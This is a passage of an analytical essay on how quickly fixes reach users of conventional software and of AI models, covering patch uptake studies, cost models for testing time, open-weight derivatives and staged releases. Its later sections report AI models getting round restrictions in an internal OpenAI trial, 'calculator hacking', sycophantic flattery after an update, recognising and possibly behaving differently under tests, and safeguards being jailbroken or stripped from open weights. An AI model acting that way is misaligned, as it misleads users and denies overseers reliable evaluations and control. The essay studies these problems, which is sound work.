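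Murciano-Goroff and colleagues' suggestion that vendors say less about the flaws they fix looks less promising now. A vendor can leave the explanation out of its announcement, but it can't hide the changed code from someone who has both versions. Keeping a flaw secret before the patch is also getting harder. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw before its patch was public, when he knew only roughly what the flaw involved.

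### Ten Windows programs, 2008–2012

The most detailed study of how patches spread among ordinary computers, *The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015), is now old. It tracked 1,593 flaws in ten popular Windows programs on 8.4 million computers. The owners used Symantec security software and had agreed to share data, so the researchers could see which version of each program was installed, even if nobody ever opened the program.

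The vendors were mostly prompt, and patching began within a week of disclosure for 77% of the flaws. Users were slower. It typically took 45 days for half of the affected computers to get the patch, and about a fifth of the patches did not reach half of the affected computers during the study.

| Program | Days to reach half of computers | Days to reach 90% | Share of updates that reached 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
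| Chrome | 15 | 246 | 93% |
| Firefox | 36 | 179 | 39% |
| Microsoft Word | 79 | 799 | 50% |
| Adobe Reader | 188 | 219 | 13% |
| Adobe Flash Player | 247 | 689 | 5% |

The times in the third column are medians for only the updates that reached 90%, so they make the slower programs look faster than they were. Adobe Reader seems to have reached 90% sooner than Chrome, but only about one in eight of its updates ever did.

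Chrome updated itself from its first version, yet its fixes took eight months to reach 90% of copies. An earlier study using Google's own records found that 97% of Chrome copies had a new version within 21 days. That study could count only copies in use, while Nappa and colleagues also counted unused ones.

A user who updates one copy of a program can still be attacked through another. Half of the computers had the Flash software twice, once in the browser and once inside another Adobe program called Air. An owner who updated only the browser's copy might think she was safe, but an attacker could still send her a video file that opened in the old one. Nappa and colleagues found 80 flaws in code that two programs shared. The patches for the two programs came out a median of 11 days apart, and in one case 118 days apart. In the meantime, attackers could study the first patch to learn how to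 attack the program that was still unpatched.

Nappa and colleagues also looked at 54 flaws for which they could date the first known exploit (a working method of attack). When the exploit appeared, typically no more than 14% of the affected computers were safe. The true figure was probably lower, because exploits often circulate before anyone records them. However, they cite research suggesting that attackers used only about 15% of known flaws. Most of the delay in patching therefore did no harm, though users couldn't know in advance which delays would be harmful.

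### Slow organisations

Most browsers now update themselves, so the figures for home computers would probably be better today. Organisations have more to update and more reasons to wait, and a study by Murciano-Goroff and colleagues (on the American Economic Association's 2024 programme) shows that they behave differently from home users.

Their data came from the Internet Archive, which regularly saves copies of websites. Its records include the version of the software running each site, so the researchers could see when each organisation updated its Apache web server. During the 19 years they studied, people discovered 28 severe flaws in Apache and 130 lesser ones. An organisation can't choose when somebody discovers a flaw, so each discovery served as a natural experiment in how quickly organisations respond.

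They found that 76% of organisations still lacked a fix for a severe flaw after six months, and that in October 2004 nearly every organisation in the sample was running a version with a publicly known severe flaw. The characteristics they could measure explained little of the difference between fast and slow organisations. Most of it came from lasting habits, with some organisations updating routinely and others hardly ever. Organisations with technically complex websites took longer to update, and those that rented space from cloud providers were quicker.

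The 76% may be somewhat too high, because some suppliers of Linux, the operating system that many web servers run, fix a flaw without changing the version number. A server fixed this way can look unpatched from outside.

Organisations also took longer to install major new versions and updates with many new features than small updates that only fixed flaws. A vendor that combines fixes with new features in one update may therefore cause organisations to install the fixes later.

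### Repairs and attacks since 2025

More recent figures cover the flaws in a public catalogue, kept by the American cybersecurity agency CISA, of those that attackers are known to be using. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of these in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). The median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Exploiting a flaw had also become the most common way to start a breach, at 31% of cases.

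Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, attributes the rise in unpatched systems to a heavier workload rather than less effort. His company, Qualys, supplied Verizon with more than a billion records of repairs, each for one flaw on one system. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35% of the affected systems were still open to it, compared with 27% in 2024. But the median time from detecting a case to closing it stayed at nine days, and organisations closed more cases than ever. The total number of cases had grown by 78% in a year, to 527 million. Qualys sells software for managing this work, so it has an interest in showing that people can't keep up by hand. But Verizon found that the typical organisation had 50% more of these flaws to patch than a year earlier.

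Attackers now begin exploiting flaws much sooner. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, found that exploitation began an average of 63 days after the patch in 2018 and one day before it in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. For 2025, Mandiant estimated an average of seven days before the patch. The Zero Day Clock, an online tracker cited by Infosecurity Magazine, put the average at a week after disclosure in 2025 and one day after in 2026. The 2025 figures differ partly because Mandiant counts from the patch and the Zero Day Clock counts from disclosure.

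Patches are still useful even if the average is negative. The average covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and a few that they exploited secretly for months can lower it a lot. More attackers also tend to start exploiting a flaw after the patch is released. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before Microsoft fixed it in July 2025, and three more started afterwards. An organisation that patched at once would have been safe from those three.

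AI doesn't explain the figures up to 2025. Mandiant doesn't consider the breaches of 2025 to have been the direct result of AI (Kutscher 2026, *M-Trends 2026*), and Verizon's data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*). The evidence that AI speeds up attacks comes from the tests and attacks of 2026.

AI's effect on repair is less clear. Mozilla has moved its small Firefox updates from a monthly schedule to a roughly weekly one. Experts quoted in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) expect AI eventually to find and patch flaws by itself, but they expect attackers to benefit two or three years before defenders do. Until then, AI could even slow the installation of fixes. If it finds more flaws, vendors will issue more patches, and Qualys's records suggest that organisations already have more than they can handle.

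### Why users wait

Installing an update interrupts work. Even Firefox, which downloads its fixes in the background, needs a restart before they take effect, and someone with twenty pages open may put that off for days. Users also have many updates to handle. Nappa and colleagues cite a finding that the owner of a typical Windows computer had to manage 14 separate update systems.

An organisation's programs often depend on one another. The payroll program may send its results to the bank through a second program, for example, and a small change in a file's format could stop everyone's wages. SC Media's columnist writes that before changing a working system, an organisation may have to check connected programs, test the change on a copy, make backups, plan how to undo the change, get approvals and schedule a time. Few organisations could do all of this in 51 minutes.

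Some equipment is hard to stop. A hospital can't restart a medical device whenever a patch comes out, and a factory may allow changes only on fixed days. The boxes that connect a company's network to the outside world are especially hard to restart, because doing so cuts everybody off. SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR Flags Major Patch Delays on VPNs, Edge Appliances* reports that organisations fully patched barely half of the exploited flaws in such devices, and took a median of 32 days.

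Sometimes the delay comes before users can install a fix. Fixes for the core of Android took a median of 30 to 40 weeks to reach users because each phone maker had to pass them on, according to research that Nappa and colleagues cite.

Users who know more about security tend to patch sooner. Among the Windows users, half of those with security analysts' tools on their computers had patched within 18 days, instead of 45. News of an attack also prompts people to patch. When the Code Red worm spread in 2001, there was a burst of patching two weeks later, as it began to spread again. Many users evidently could have installed the patch earlier but did so only once the danger seemed real.

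### One user's delay is another's risk

Suppose installing a fix takes a bookkeeper half an hour, worth $20. If she skips it, she can expect to lose $15 to an attack. Attackers could also use her computer to reach her customers and suppliers, who can expect to lose $30 between them. Skipping the fix therefore saves her $5 but leaves the whole group, including her, $25 worse off.

August and Tunca (2006) modelled this problem. According to Murciano-Goroff and colleagues' summary, users in the model consider their own future costs and risks but ignore the effect on other people. When a company sells the software for profit, these users patch too little, and the vendor would have to subsidise patching to get the best result. In the example, a payment of a little over $5 would change the bookkeeper's mind. It would not change what organisations do if they never look at their updates, and the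 Apache study suggests there are many of these.

This is moral hazard among users, and it can compound the problem of the vendor's own weak incentives to issue patches promptly. Users who patch also weaken the incentive for the rest, because a worm spreads slowly when most computers have the patch and the last few owners have less to fear.

### Automatic updates

With automatic updating, users no longer have to decide whether to install a fix. In figures that Nappa and colleagues quote, fewer than 5% of Windows users had every patch before Microsoft turned on automatic updates by default, and 90% did afterwards. About 80% received a new patch within 24 hours. In their own data, versions that updated silently reached half of computers in 27 days, compared with 41 days for those that needed the user's help. The difference isn't larger partly because automatic updating doesn't reach every forgotten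 copy and some users switch it off.

The main drawback of automatic updates is that a faulty one also reaches everyone quickly. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its Falcon program, which many organisations run on their Windows computers. The file described new methods of attack for Falcon to detect, and Falcon installed it automatically. The file crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments.

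CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this didn't help computers that had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. The company's review found that a bug in its automatic checker had let the file through. The company had also sent the file to all customers at once instead of starting with a few. Some customers had set their software to stay one version behind to avoid this kind of problem, but that setting didn't apply to files of this type.

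To users who delay updates, the outage looks like a good reason to wait, but if everyone waited, nobody would discover the fault. Releasing an update to a small group first limits the damage but leaves everyone else exposed to attack for longer. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that updates an organisation's computers in groups, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of them, according to Xiao and colleagues, and doesn't force a restart until day 11. That schedule was cautious but reasonable when attackers needed weeks to exploit a flaw.

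### Uptake and the best testing time

The release-timing model shows how much uptake matters for testing. The payroll program again starts with 100 defects, testers find a tenth of those remaining each week, and a week of testing and delay costs $50,000. Suppose a residual defect does $80,000 of harm if nobody installs the fix, and the fix costs $10,000 to make and send out. If a share *u* of customers install it in time, each residual defect costs

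*k* = $10,000 + $80,000 × (1 − *u*).

| Patch uptake | Cost of each residual defect | Best testing time | Residual defects | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $50,000 | 23.0 weeks | 10 | $1.65m |
| 90% | $18,000 | 12.8 weeks | 28 | $1.14m |
| 100% | $10,000 | 6.9 weeks | 50 | $0.85m |

The fix costs $10,000 in every row, so a company that considered only that cost would test for 6.9 weeks regardless of how many customers installed the fix. That mistake would cost the company about $0.1 million with 90% uptake and $1.2 million with 50%.

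Each percentage point of uptake saves more when uptake is already high. Raising uptake from 50% to 90% saves $0.51 million, or about $13,000 a point, while raising it from 90% to 100% saves another $0.29 million, or $29,000 a point. Those last 10 points are probably also the hardest to gain, because they include forgotten copies and organisations that never update.

Automatic updating could bring uptake close to 100%, but the company should then include the cost of faulty updates. If one fix in 100 did $500,000 of damage, that would add $5,000 to the cost of each defect, and the best testing time would be 11.0 weeks. Customers who install fixes by hand might avoid such faults by waiting. Automatic updating would still be better than 50% uptake unless about one fix in 12 did that much damage.

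The harm from a security flaw depends on how many users have installed the fix when attackers strike. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every defect is a flaw that attackers will use, and that all the harm comes on the day they strike. If the company's customers patch as fast as the computers on Windows Autopatch and attackers need 59 days, uptake will be at least 90% and 12.8 weeks of testing will be enough. If attackers need only a few hours, hardly anyone will have the fix and each defect will cost nearly $90,000. The company should then test for 28.9 weeks, more than twice as long, even though its fixes cost the same and its customers install them just as quickly.

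AI might speed up the testers as well. If they found defects twice as fast, the best testing time against such attackers would fall from 28.9 to 17.9 weeks, and about three defects would remain instead of six.

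## What does fixing an AI model after release involve, and whom does the fix reach?

Suppose the payroll company adds a chat assistant, built on a language model, that answers employees' questions about their wages. If the payroll program miscalculates overtime for night shifts, a programmer can find the rule and correct it. But if the assistant explains the overtime rules wrongly, there is no faulty line of code to replace, because each answer depends on billions of parameters. Developers don't write these parameters by hand but set them through training, which adjusts them gradually over a huge number of examples.

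A model can also turn out badly without any single mistake. Developers usually finish a model by scoring its trial answers and adjusting it to give more answers like the ones that score well. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, and OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. A developer may therefore be unsure what to undo, even if it knows everything it changed.

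### From new instructions to withdrawal

The quickest fix is usually to change the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. OpenAI did this on the Sunday night after it finished releasing the update. Willison (2025) published a comparison showing that the old instructions had told the model to adapt to the user's "tone and preference". The payroll company could likewise write the correct night-shift rule into its assistant's instructions within an hour. But models don't always follow instructions, and an instruction applies to every conversation, so one that stops flattery might also make the assistant curt with an employee whose wages are late.

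A filter is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that checks requests or answers and blocks some of them. Adjusting an existing filter can take hours, though building and testing a new one will probably take much longer. A filter doesn't change the model, so it can't damage the model's other skills, but it can block harmless requests. For example, a filter against tax fraud might block an employee's question about which expenses she can deduct.

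The provider can also switch off a feature or limit who may use it, even without knowing what caused the problem. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* mentions limiting a model to trusted users as one option if its risks become unacceptable. Everyone else then loses the model's benefits, including people who would never have misused it.

OpenAI took about 24 hours to return to an earlier version, partly because it wanted to avoid causing new faults. A rollback undoes any harm the update did, but also any improvements it made. Rolling back doesn't help if the earlier version has the same flaw.

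Retraining is slower. OpenAI released five major updates to that model in about a year, roughly one every ten weeks, though these were not mainly repairs. *Beyond Learning* (2026), a paper on restoring lost skills, warns that retraining is too slow for a rapid recovery and that an updated model can do worse at tasks the old one handled reliably. It proposes transplanting parts of one model into another instead.

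Developers can limit such damage by testing for it. *LLM Post-Training as Brownfield Maintenance* (2026) describes a patch meant to make a model already in use better at programming contests. The patch consisted of 9,697 training examples, about 1.5% of the model's examples on code. The developers would accept it only if the model's scores on two sets of mathematics problems fell by no more than one point. This condition protects the model's mathematics, but the tests would not detect a decline in skills they don't cover.

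Researchers are also trying to edit the parameters directly. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) tested this on models that wrote outdated code, with edits meant to make them use the current version of a programming tool. The edits had small side effects on unrelated code in two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, and larger ones in a model with 1 billion. Each repair also slightly changed which parts of the model mattered most for the remaining errors, so a list of places to repair soon goes out of date. This is the closest thing to replacing a faulty line of code, but so far it works on narrow facts, such as which inputs a function accepts.

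As a last resort, a provider can withdraw the model. It could do this in minutes, but it normally gives customers weeks or months to move to another model, and the flawed model stays in use until then.

### Cause or symptom

New instructions and filters leave the flaw in the model and are meant to keep it from showing. Retraining changes the model itself, but perhaps not very deeply. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) rarely alters what a model can do. It typically adds a thin "wrapper" over the old abilities, and a little more training can bring them back. A model trained to refuse a dangerous question may therefore still be able to answer it. By Rao and colleagues' definitions, much safety training would then be closer to a shallow fix than to a deep one.

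O'Brien and colleagues propose removing the cause by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. Early evidence suggests this can work without harming useful abilities, but it's unclear how precisely developers can target the filtering. It also can't fix a model already in use, because the developer would have to train a replacement from scratch. So for some flaws, developers have to make the most thorough fix before release.

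Blocking a model's wrong answers without correcting their cause is often good enough. If a filter catches every wrong answer about night shifts, the error that remains in the model doesn't harm the employees. The weakness of such a fix shows mainly when someone is trying to get around it.

### How well do safety fixes hold?

A corrected overtime rule in the payroll program usually stays corrected because nobody is trying to break it again, whereas people keep looking for new ways past an AI model's safeguards against misuse. The British government's AI Security Institute has tested such safeguards by attacking them, with the cooperation of leading AI companies. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's experts got past the safeguards of every system they tested. The methods they found worked across many kinds of harmful request, and the answers were nearly as accurate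 as those of a similar model without safeguards.

But getting past the safeguards has become harder. The Institute's experts needed 10 minutes to get past one system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another system released six months later. The Institute attributes such progress to extra layers of protection and to finding and fixing weaknesses faster. It expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did.

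Those two systems don't represent the whole field. Companies defend against biological misuse more heavily than against most other kinds, and the Institute found that basic, widely known methods worked against some recent systems. More capable models weren't much better protected, with differences in capability accounting for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The Institute thinks the effort a company puts into its defences matters most. Its results cover models released up to October 2025, and newer safeguards may be stronger.

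A developer that expects to fix each weakness only once will underestimate the cost. If the payroll company had to renew a $10,000 fix every two months because people kept finding ways around it, that one weakness would cost $60,000 a year, plus any harm each new method did before the company noticed it. But a fix that makes a weakness take hours to exploit instead of minutes will discourage many people, even though it doesn't stop an expert.

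### Users of hosted models

A hosted model's provider can change it for everybody at once, but business customers can often choose to stay on an older version.

| Who uses the model | When a repaired model arrives | Can the maker force the change? |
|---|---|---|
| A person chatting on the provider's website | Within about a day of release | Yes |
| A business that always uses the provider's current version | Within about a day of release | Yes |
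| A business that has fixed on a dated version | When it moves to a newer one | Yes, by shutting down the old one |
| Someone running a downloaded copy | When they download the new version, if ever | No |
| Someone running a modified descendant | When somebody modifies the new version in the same way, if ever | No |

Requesting a dated version of a model is called pinning. A program that requests "gpt-4o" gets whichever version OpenAI currently offers under that name, while one that requests "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" keeps getting the version from that date. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common mistakes in programs that use language models, recommends always pinning, because otherwise the model's parameters, instructions and filters can change without notice. This is good advice for the payroll company, which has tested its assistant with one version and doesn't want its behavior to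 change unexpectedly. But it means that a careful customer gets repairs to the model itself later than a careless one, because a pinned customer receives them only after moving to a newer version. The provider could still put a new filter around the old version, since both run on its servers.

Customers mostly don't replace a retired model until after it shuts down. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched public code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work, for changes that moved an application off a model that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had retired. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date. In the raw sample, the median change came 39 days after shutdown. In 94% of cases, the model's name was written into the program itself, so somebody had to edit the code to change it.

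Not all of these applications were broken in the meantime. Among the late changes that two people checked by hand, 40% repaired a working product and 45% were planned changes whose descriptions mentioned no failure. But some failures were hard to notice. One application that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" to everything, because its programmers had set that as the response to an error and the error was now permanent.

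Longer notice seems to help customers make changes on time. OpenAI promises at least six months for its main models and as little as two weeks for previews, while Anthropic promises at least 60 days. Customers made 89% of their changes late when Anthropic retired models with 60 to 114 days' notice, but only about 13% when OpenAI retired a programming interface with a year's notice. However, there were only 13 retirements to compare, and customers may have planned ahead for the interface's retirement because leaving it meant rewriting code. For one OpenAI preview model, about 97% of the changes came late despite six months' notice.

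Longer notice before a shutdown also keeps the old version in use, along with any flaws it has. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4, which dates from March 2023, for shutdown on 23 October 2026. But a provider that removes a flawed version quickly has to break some customers' applications.

Most of the burden of a sudden shutdown falls on customers. An application that only sends text to the model typically needed six new lines of code, but one built on a fine-tuned model needed nearly 700, because the customer's own training didn't carry over. Yet only 8% of the changes moved to another provider, so a provider that gives short notice loses little business. This looks like a mild form of moral hazard, although customers also choose to ignore the notices. Customers don't seem to learn from the experience. Among 85 projects that went through more than one retirement, 73% of the changes came late both the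 first time and afterwards, though with so few projects Kim could have missed a moderate improvement.

A fix to a hosted model still reaches users much faster than a patch to ordinary software. Most users of a hosted model can have the fix within a day, and the provider can eventually force the rest to switch to the fixed version. With ordinary software, a patch typically took more than a month to reach half of the computers that Nappa and colleagues studied.

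### Downloaded models and their descendants

The maker of an open-weight model can publish a better version but can't install it on users' computers, and so "cannot guarantee that updates will be adopted by users", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The same is true of the makers of programs without automatic updates. But Windows users rarely want to remove a security patch, whereas some people download an open-weight model precisely because they can remove its safeguards. Filters supplied with the model don't solve this, because they are trivial for users to disable, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

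Old versions of models remain popular. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives download counts through May 2026 from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, was the most downloaded model of its size, with 152 million downloads, and a version of Llama 2, from 2023, was still ninth. The original R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had 24.8 million downloads, nearly three times as many as the update DeepSeek published in May 2025.

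These are totals since release, so they tend to be higher for older models, and they count automatic tests as well as people. Users seem to switch models faster where other companies host open models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Meta's share of the use of leading open models fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero by August. But about a tenth of the new derivatives on Hugging Face in early 2026 were still built on Llama, although Meta had released few models in the previous year.

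Derivatives are copies of a model that someone has fine-tuned, merged with another model or otherwise altered. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traced 146 derivatives back to a single model from IBM. Some derivatives have derivatives of their own, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimates that 7% of downloads go to models at least two steps away from the original. The maker's safety tests covered only the original. Fixing the original doesn't fix a derivative unless someone repeats the alterations on the fixed version, and the person who made them may have lost interest.

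A study of a different kind of flaw suggests that this rarely happens. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) followed 16,977 models that a security database had flagged, mostly for dangers in the files themselves, such as hidden code, rather than for harmful answers. They found 22% of these models in public code, across 5,040 projects, and 419 further models built on them. One popular model came in a file format that can run an attacker's code when someone opens the file. A safer format exists, but only four of the model's 24 derivatives used it. Some of the code that mentions flagged models is only for testing, so the number of people at risk is unclear.

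No repair by the developer will help where people have deliberately removed a model's safeguards. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 such models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies that run on ordinary computers. About 89 new models appeared each month before November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards, when removing safeguards had become easier. These counts are approximate because an AI model did the sorting and nobody checked its accuracy. An earlier survey that the paper cites found that such models complied with 74% of unsafe requests.

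A website can take such models down, which makes them harder for casual users to find, but other people will often have copied them already. After 10a Labs finished counting, an account with 936 of the compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face, but further copies remained elsewhere. Removal might work better if it targeted the few accounts that do most of the copying, since three of them made 52% of the compressed copies.

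The release-timing model gives a rough idea of how low uptake should affect testing time. Suppose a developer offers an AI model both on its own servers and as a download, with half of the use in each form. A fix reaches everyone on the servers but only one in five of the downloaded copies, so uptake is 60%. With the same invented costs as before, each residual defect costs $42,000 instead of $10,000, and the best testing time is 21.3 weeks instead of 6.9. A developer that considered only its own servers would therefore test for about a third as long as it should.

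### What outsiders can repair

Open weights also help with fixing, because many more people can look for faults and try to correct them. Few outsiders could afford to train a large model, and with a hosted model they can study only its answers. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that companies with closed models often adopt safety techniques that researchers first developed on open ones. It also judges that the techniques for limiting the risks of open-weight models are still immature.

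Outsiders can also work on a model's derivatives, which the original maker is unlikely to do. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) presents a training-free safety patch for models that have lost some of their safeguards through fine-tuning. The patch has many possible targets, since the four small models in the study had about 2,700 labelled derivatives between them.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open weights misses the real problem, because fine-tuning can also remove a closed model's safeguards if the provider lets customers fine-tune it, as most commercial providers do. The paper is right that safeguards are fragile. But a provider can detect an attempt to remove them and cut the customer off, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out, and nobody can do that with a downloaded copy.

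Outsiders who repair a model also have to get the fix to the people running copies of it, and they have no better way to do that than the developer has. A hospital that runs an open-weight model and wants it to be safe may well look for a patch and install it, but someone who chose a model because it had no safeguards won't. Outside repair should therefore help much more with accidental faults than with deliberate misuse.

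Unlike users of hosted models, users of open weights can't have their model shut down once they have downloaded it. If the payroll company ran its assistant on a downloaded copy, it could keep the version it had tested for as long as it liked, but it would have to find and install any repairs itself.

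## Does early deployment find problems that longer testing would miss?

The payroll company can test its chat assistant with every question its staff can think of, but employees will still ask things nobody thought of. OpenAI argues that AI developers should therefore release models early and use what they learn from each release to make the next models safer, an approach it calls iterative deployment. If the argument is right, a developer that releases a model sooner isn't necessarily being careless, because it may learn things from the release that it wouldn't learn from another month of testing.

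### The case for learning from use

OpenAI gave its reasons in its 2025 statement on safety and alignment. It once expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any mental work a person can, to arrive in a sudden leap. In that case, developers could learn little about it from earlier systems. OpenAI now expects a long series of gradually more useful systems. If each is only somewhat more capable than the last, problems in one model give some warning of problems in the next, and they appear while the model can still do relatively little damage.

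OpenAI also doubts that anyone can foresee every problem from theory. Real users try things that researchers would not, including new kinds of misuse, and developers can learn from each attempt. Early deployment also gives society time to adapt. A school whose pupils have a chatbot that writes passable essays can rethink its homework before they get one that writes excellent essays. Private testing doesn't give the school that time. The company concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

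The statement describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and it doesn't recommend releasing everything. If a model became too risky, OpenAI might keep it private and release only a tool or technology that the model had developed.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a more general version of the argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, which means preventing harm, with resilience, which means learning from errors and recovering from them. He thought resilience was usually better. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review of the book, explains why. Wildavsky believed that the same actions bring both safety and harm, so a rule against risky trials also stops people from discovering things that would make them safer. He preferred anticipation only when people can predict what will go wrong and know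 what to do about it. Developers often can't do either with AI models, so his rule seems to favour trying them out.

But Wildavsky wrote that people should "sample the unknown in small doses", and releasing a new model to millions of people in a day is not a small dose. He also accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Short thought he relied too heavily on experience and neglected basic science. If people predict dangers badly because their theories are poor, better theories might improve safety more than additional trials would.

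### A failure that happens once in a million uses

The case for learning from use is easiest to see with a rare failure. Suppose a popular chatbot gives a seriously harmful answer once in a million uses. If testers try 10,000 interactions, the probability that they see the failure at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000,

or about 1%. Twice as many tests would raise it to only about 2%, and the testers would need about three million to have a 95% chance.

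If people use the chatbot ten million times a day, a full release will reveal the failure on the first day, after about ten occurrences. The developer could instead use a staged release, giving the chatbot to larger and larger groups and deciding at each step whether to continue. If the release started with 1% of users, the failure would take about ten days to appear, but it would have happened only about once by then.

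The full release does more harm because failures continue while the developer reacts. Under the table's assumptions, the developer needs three days to repair the chatbot and leaves it running in the meantime.

| Share of users | Average wait for the first failure | Further failures during the repair | Average wait for the first report, if users report one failure in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.4 hours | 30 | 5 days |
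| 10% | 1 day | 3 | 50 days |
| 1% | 10 days | 0.3 | 500 days |

The last column shows how much depends on somebody noticing the failure. If users report only one failure in 50, about 50 will happen before the first report, however small the release. In a release to 1% of users, there is a 94% chance that the developer gets no reports in the first month. The developer might then conclude that the chatbot is safe and release it to everyone.

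The calculation also holds only if the first users resemble later ones. If they are mostly programmers, they may never ask the kind of question that causes the failure. It also requires that one failure be tolerable, which is not the case when the damage can't be undone.

Testers also don't have to behave like ordinary users. Skilled testers look for trouble, and if their questions provoke a one-in-a-million failure 1,000 times as often as ordinary questions do, 10,000 tests will produce it about ten times. Ordinary questions are enough to find common failures, since one that happens once in 1,000 uses would also appear about ten times in 10,000 tests. In a full release with ten million uses on the first day, that same failure would happen about 10,000 times. The difficulty of finding rare failures therefore doesn't justify skipping the tests that find common ones, and it wouldn't by itself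 justify the shorter tests that some news reports describe at AI companies.

### Predicting failures before release

Developers may be able to estimate the risk of some rare failures before they happen. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so it might refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once. A test that asks once would probably record a refusal. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how likely the model is to comply.

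They found that the highest of these probabilities rises in a regular way as the number of different requests grows, so they fit a curve to the ten highest in a small test and extend it to a much larger number of requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Even forecasts this rough could warn a developer about a danger that never appeared in the test. But they depend on later requests resembling the test requests, so they can't predict what will happen when people find a new use for the model.

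OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to make tests more like real use. The company takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the last answer and has the new model write a replacement. It then counts how often the new model misbehaves and uses that to predict how often it will do so after release. Once the model is released, the company can check the prediction against real conversations.

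In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues simulated deployment for four releases, using about 1.3 million conversations. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common with a new model. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts predicted it correctly in seven. The simulation's estimates of how often a misbehaviour would occur were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

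But the largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had searched for information. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2. Overall, the simulation's estimates for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that it would misbehave as often as its predecessor. The method was more useful for misbehaviour whose frequency had changed a lot, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

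The simulation partly supports the case for iterative deployment, because OpenAI needed conversations from earlier releases to build it. But once a developer has such conversations, it can find many common problems without exposing anyone to the new model. Williams and colleagues report that their method would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before that model's release, though they established this only after the release. Outsiders can run a rougher version on public conversations. Its average error is a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's version.

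Release is still better for finding rare failures and new uses. OpenAI says the simulation can't be expected to measure anything that happens less often than once in 200,000 messages, so it would be little help with the one-in-a-million failure. Old conversations also can't show what people will do with abilities the old model lacked.

### Models that recognise a test

More testing helps less if the model behaves differently during tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify records of conversations and coding sessions as tests or real use. There were 413 records from tests and 333 from real use. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the strongest 89%. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

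Some tests are particularly easy for models to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify several sets of traditional tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of each set as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It labelled only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests.

Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test, not whether they then behave differently. But OpenAI writes on its alignment blog that this awareness has already influenced the results of some tests of whether models behave as intended. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one leading model. The model had referred to being tested so often that the evaluator didn't think the results were reliable.

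A model that detects a test might behave better than it would in real use, because its work is likely to be checked, or worse, because nothing in the test is real. Running the same tests for another month would produce the same misleading results. Real use would show how the model actually behaves, if someone monitored it, but any harm it did would be real. More realistic tests avoid that harm, and the simulated conversations suggest that developers can build them.

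### A limited release inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example of a problem that the company's tests missed. OpenAI had built a model that could work on a hard problem by itself for very long periods, and allowed limited use of it inside the company. Earlier models usually stopped and told the user when they met a restriction, but the new one often kept trying and sometimes got round it. In some cases each step looked acceptable but the whole sequence did not.

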